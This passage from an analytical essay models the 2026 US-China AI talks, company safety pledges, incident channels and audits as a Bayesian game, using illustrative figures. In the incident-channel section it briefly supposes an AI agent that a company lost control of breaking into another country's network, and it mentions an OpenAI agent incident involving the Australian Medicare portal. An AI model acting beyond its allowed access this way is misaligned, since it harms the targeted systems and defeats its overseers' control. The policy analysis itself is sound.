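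Bets could narrow the choice of prior probabilities. Suppose one developer puts the risk of losing control at 10 per cent and another at 40 per cent, and a ticket pays 1 if control is lost. A third party could buy the ticket from the first developer for 0.15, sell it to the second for 0.35, and keep 0.20 whatever happens. Nau's *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* shows that ruling out such certain profits can reconcile a common prior with personal probabilities. But nobody could collect on a bet about a catastrophe that ended the market. Nau also points out that the odds risk-averse players accept reflect more than their beliefs.

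Another option is to use a range of priors. Nau's solution to a game is typically a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. In the worked game, suppose the probability that a rival is conditional is known only to lie between 0.40 and 0.60. Without verification the trust threshold is 0.50, so whether conditional types could hold depends on which prior is right. A detection probability of 0.2 lowers the threshold to 0.36, which is below the whole range, so restraint among conditional types becomes possible whichever prior is right. The model gives a definite answer less often as the range widens.

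The safest results are true for every prior, like the finding that a detection probability of 1/4 allows every type to hold in the worked game. Such results show that an agreement could last, but not that the players will reach it, because it is also an equilibrium for every type to train.

Although they don't depend on the odds on the rival's type, they do depend on beliefs about the danger of AI, because those beliefs affect the payoffs. A developer that thinks the danger is small may value a successful secret run at 10 instead of 5, and deterring it then requires a detection probability of 0.67. Two sides that disagree about how dangerous AI is could still keep an agreement, but its verification would have to be strong enough to deter the more optimistic side.

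## The 2026 talks written as a game

In 2026 the United States and China opened official talks on AI, and several of the largest AI companies made new safety promises. Modelled as a Bayesian game, the talks and promises change what the players know about accidents, but so far they give no player a new reason to hold back a training run.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials held the first session in September, during a round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

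Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the results. The seventh item establishes the dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", schedules the next exchange for November, and provides for a communication channel for AI incidents. It does not limit training or provide for verification.

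The American version differs a little. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", a term the Chinese list never uses (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Neither version defines an incident. In mid-November, EconoTimes (2026) reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* that public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

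It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said beforehand that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November would advance the dialogue, and that the two sides would share methods for testing models (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He did not commit to slowing development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026)). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, but neither the official Chinese summary, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), nor Bessent's account of the trip mentions a session of the dialogue.

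Bessent's account includes an agreement on military AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first described it as covering "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later as a much narrower rule that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. In the Chinese summary, Xi calls for AI to stay under human control, but the summary doesn't mention military decisions. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

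Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). The same day he said he opposed strong regulation and would not allow it.

An understanding that one government announces and the other leaves out of its summary is a weak basis for an agreement. Unless each side knows what the other thinks it promised, it cannot tell a violation from a difference of interpretation.

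### What the companies promised

On 29 September, companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In early December the White House set dates for some of them. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These steps don't limit training, and neither do the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, which are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have a common standard to audit against.

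The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

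### Players, types and moves

A model of this situation needs at least four kinds of player:

| Player | Types that others can't rule out | What it can observe | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Would limit training if China did; wants to stay ahead whatever China does | What its companies disclose, released models, intelligence on China | Chip controls, alerts, limits on its companies |
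| Chinese government | Would limit training if the US did; wants the US to slow down while it catches up | What its companies disclose, released models, US chip policy, intelligence on the US | Support for its own chip industry, alerts, limits on its companies |
| US companies | Conditional or racing, with different capabilities and evidence of danger | Their own models and incidents, rivals' releases | Hold or train, report or conceal incidents, sign pledges |
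| Chinese companies | The same, with fewer advanced chips | The same | The same |

The game then runs as follows:

1. Chance draws a type for every player.
2. Companies see their own test results and incidents, and choose what to tell their governments.
3. The governments exchange messages and set their policies on chips and training.
4. Companies hold or train.
5. If a company trains in secret, the other side finds out in time with probability d.

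There are currently no training limits or inspections. If each country has the payoffs of the worked game, a conditional government would hold under these conditions only if it put a probability of at least 1/2 on the other country holding. Trump has said he won't allow strong regulation, and Beijing has published no promise to stop training either. Each government therefore has good reason to expect the other to train, so it trains too.

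In this equilibrium, every type trains. An outsider who sees both countries racing learns nothing about whether either is a racing type, because two conditional governments would behave the same way.

Baliga and Sjöström showed that talk can sometimes move rivals out of such an equilibrium. The messages in their model are about whether the sender will arm, but in the 2026 talks neither government has yet told the other that it would hold back a training run if the other did.

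### Which signals cost anything

Most of the signals in the talks require little sacrifice from the sender. In September, Xi urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted them (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)). Xi's call doesn't show whether the Chinese government is conditional or wants time to catch up, because either type would urge safeguards and benefit from a slower American industry.

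Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump had said before the meeting that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. He may have been bargaining, but if he meant it, Washington's estimate of China's type was quite different from the one Xi's words suggested.

The military pledge is easy to make for another reason. Bessent argued that it has "nothing to do with competition". That is true if each side would keep humans in command whatever the other did, since both would then be pledging what they would have done anyway. If automated command let one side act faster, each might want to keep humans in charge only as long as the other did. The pledge would then matter more, but each side would also need some way to check that the other was keeping it.

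Chip policy costs real money. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Sellers lose business, so the move carries more weight than a statement. Suppose Beijing starts with even odds that Washington is willing to accept limits on both sides. It thinks a willing government would tighten the rules at such a moment with probability 0.4 and an unwilling one with probability 0.8. The new rules lower its estimate to one third. If a willing government would make friendly remarks at the summit with probability 0.9, and an unwilling one with probability 0.8, the remarks raise the estimate only to 36 per cent. (All these figures are invented.)

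The restrictions can also affect restraint by limiting China's capability. In the worked game, a developer with racing aims that was far behind would hold if it thought its rival was at least 2/3 likely to hold. Keeping China behind could therefore make its restraint possible, but only if Beijing expected the United States to hold back too, and the restrictions suggest the opposite. Such restraint would also end once China had enough chips of its own. Bessent said that China had placed few orders for the Nvidia H200, the best chip it may buy under licence, while it tries to build its own. He thought China was "probably many years behind".

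The company pledges fall in between. An outside auditor costs money and may find something embarrassing. But all six companies accepted the deadline, and a racing company could easily pay for an auditor if the audit did not restrict its training. The Paris Call divided the companies, though probably not by type. Google and Meta stayed out but agreed to hire auditors at home, so their absence may reflect their view of international pledges more than their view of safety.

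### A state is not one player

Harsanyi's model gives each player one set of aims, but a government has several. In May, Bessent told CNBC that he knew nothing about approvals for H200 sales to China and that the Commerce Department made such decisions (The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In November he played down differences between the Treasury and Commerce over chips, saying that all officials followed the president's instructions. A Chinese negotiator who reaches an understanding with the Treasury still has to estimate which department will prevail.

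The model can represent this by letting chance decide who prevails. For a single decision, it doesn't matter to Beijing whether it is unsure of the president's aims or unsure whose advice he will take, but over several rounds it matters a lot. If the president has fixed aims, each decision is evidence about the next, but if a different department wins each time, Beijing might learn very little about the next decision from a year of friendly ones.

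Companies complicate the model further, because a government can promise restraint without knowing whether its companies will comply. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 0.8 probability that an American promise to hold is sincere. Five American laboratories would each obey with probability 0.9, independently of one another, and one secret run by any of them would be enough to gain a lead. The probability that the whole country holds is then

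0.8 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.47,

which is below the trust threshold of 1/2. A conditional Chinese government would therefore train, although the American government and every one of its laboratories would probably hold. If the laboratories all obeyed or all disobeyed together, the probability would be 0.72, and restraint would be possible. The same calculation applies to Chinese laboratories as Washington sees them.

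Companies can also be more cautious than their government. The heads of the largest American laboratories endorsed a slower pace less than two weeks before Trump said he wanted to leave AI where it was. Three American companies are known to have signed the Paris Call without their government. A company in this position can pause its own work, but it cannot negotiate a limit with Chinese companies or bind its competitors at home.

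Divided responsibility also gives a racing government an excuse. It could let a company train in secret and, if the other side found out, claim that it hadn't known. Such a claim would sometimes be true. Suppose the other side accepts the excuse half the time and continues to hold. It then responds to a secret run with probability d/2 instead of d, so the detection probability needed to deter a racing type doubles from 1/4 to 1/2. An agreement could remove the excuse by making each government answerable for every run on its territory, whoever ordered it. That would also give governments a reason to learn more about their own companies.

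### What an incident channel would change

An incident channel changes beliefs but does not change the payoffs from a secret run. Suppose an AI agent from one country breaks into a computer network in the other. The victim thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the attack was deliberate and a 70 per cent chance that a company lost control of its agent. Assume for now that a deliberate attacker never sends an alert and that a government always sends one for an accident it knows about.

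An alert then clears up the matter, but silence is harder to interpret:

| Share of accidents the sending government learns of | Chance that the victim gets an alert | Chance that a silent case is deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 28% | 42% |
| 90% | 63% | 81% |
| 100% | 70% | 100% |

If the victim retaliates only when it is more than half sure of an attack, it never retaliates in the first row. In the second, it retaliates after every silent case, including the 7 per cent of all cases in which there was an accident that the other government hadn't heard about. A better channel helps the governments settle more accidents peacefully, but it also makes a missed alert more likely to lead to retaliation.

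So the channel depends on what companies tell their governments. Reporting can be slow. After the incident with OpenAI's agent and the Australian Medicare portal, the affected government heard nothing for about three months. An attacker might also send a false alert, claiming its attack was an accident. Alerts are more credible if sending one puts the sender at a disadvantage, such as having to reveal which system failed and let the other side examine the logs.

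A channel could also encourage restraint less directly, since a report that a company had lost control of a powerful model might convince a sceptical government that racing was more dangerous than it thought. In the worked game, cutting the value of a successful secret run from 10 to 5 lowers the required detection probability from 0.67 to 0.25. Bessent's proposed exchange of testing methods could have the same effect if the two sides agreed in advance on how to read the results. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what kinds of notice each side would give. A one-line alert would do little to change a government's view of the danger.

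### What an audit would change

Outside auditors enter the model between a company and everyone else. In the example with five laboratories, suppose auditors would discover half of all disobedient runs early enough for the government to stop them. Each laboratory then effectively holds with probability 0.95 instead of 0.9, and the probability that the country holds rises to

0.8 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.62.

That is enough for a conditional rival, provided it knows how well the audits work. Audits can therefore support an international agreement without giving foreign inspectors any access.

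But it does not address the 20 per cent chance that the government itself was insincere. A government that wanted a secret run could tell the auditors to ignore it, or could withhold their findings. If auditors found 80 per cent of forbidden runs and the government passed on only a quarter of those findings, the audits would give the rival only a 0.2 probability of learning about a forbidden run.

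The accord's auditors will also cover only one side, since all six companies are American. Washington would need comparable evidence about Chinese laboratories. An audit of internal controls also does not necessarily check whether a company is carrying out a training run that an agreement forbids.

### What a training limit would change

Of the three measures, only a training limit would define cheating. No training run violates anything until a limit exists, so there are no violations to detect. Once a limit was in place, both sides could ask whether inspectors would find a large enough share of forbidden runs to deter a racing type, and the methods for checking chips and data centres would become relevant.

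The two governments also disagree about who might run such a system. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. A Chinese spokesman said two days after the agreement that the United Nations should have the central role (Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), in Japanese). The two countries could inspect each other, so an agreement might not need an international agency. But a neutral body is the obvious candidate to confirm an alarm or hold a deposit, and Washington seems likely to reject one.

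### What nobody has measured

The figures in these examples only illustrate the mechanisms. To apply the model, an analyst would need at least these quantities:

| Quantity | Why it matters | Available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that each government is conditional | Without verification, restraint needs a trust level of 1/2 in the worked game | Public statements, which more than one type could make |
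| Value each government puts on a secret lead | Sets the detection probability needed | None that is reliable |
| Chance that a company would obey a limit | Determines whether a sincere promise holds for the whole country | Voluntary pledges, none of which has tested obedience to a limit |
| Share of serious incidents that reach the government | Determines what silence on the channel means | Cases that companies chose to disclose |
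| Detection probability and false alarm rate | Determine whether an agreement can deter racing types | Technical estimates, but no record of US-Chinese inspections |

The third and fourth quantities should be the easiest to improve, because a government can investigate its own companies without asking its rival for anything. For example, it could plant test incidents that only a few employees know about and count the resulting reports.

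The others are harder, and they may change during the talks. Bessent said in May that he did not think there would be discussions with China if China were leading. The remark implies that willingness to talk depends on who is ahead, whichever side he thought would lose interest. A government's aims would then be linked to its capability, and both could change at once if the United States lost its lead.

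### Will the talks slow AI development?

Even hopeful analysts mostly expect something short of a slowdown. An analysis published by Fudan University (2026) after the May summit judged that the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "remain promising". After the September summit, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms as an effort to make stability more durable (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). The two militaries also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. In the model, repeated contact might help the governments learn each other's types and agree on what counts as a violation, both of which they would need to do before they could negotiate a limit.

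The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published before that summit, adds in its full title that the two leaders shouldn't be counted out either. It noted that worry about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of their agenda. That is some reason for hope, because a government that fears losing control of AI gains less from racing alone. But Trump's remarks before and after the summit don't suggest that the worry had changed his policy.

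The doubters can point to the rest of the relationship. Specialists in the Stanford DigiChina forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* described the promise of the new channels as uncertain. Before the Beijing summit, Kratsios had accused Chinese entities in a White House memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new chip restrictions and the unfinished tariff deal would test the détente.

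The doubters have the better case for the near future. A slowdown would require one of the governments to propose a limit, and neither has publicly done so. Even on nuclear weapons, which Washington and Moscow had decades of experience in defining, counting and inspecting, recent talks achieved little. Trump and Xi also met Russian president Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, and the three produced only general language on nuclear risks, with no detailed arms-control agreement (EconoTimes' *Trump’s Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026)).

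Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Defining an incident, or naming an office to receive alerts, would be modest progress. An offer to limit training if the other side did the same would matter more, even without inspections, because it would be the first message in these talks about the choice the game models.
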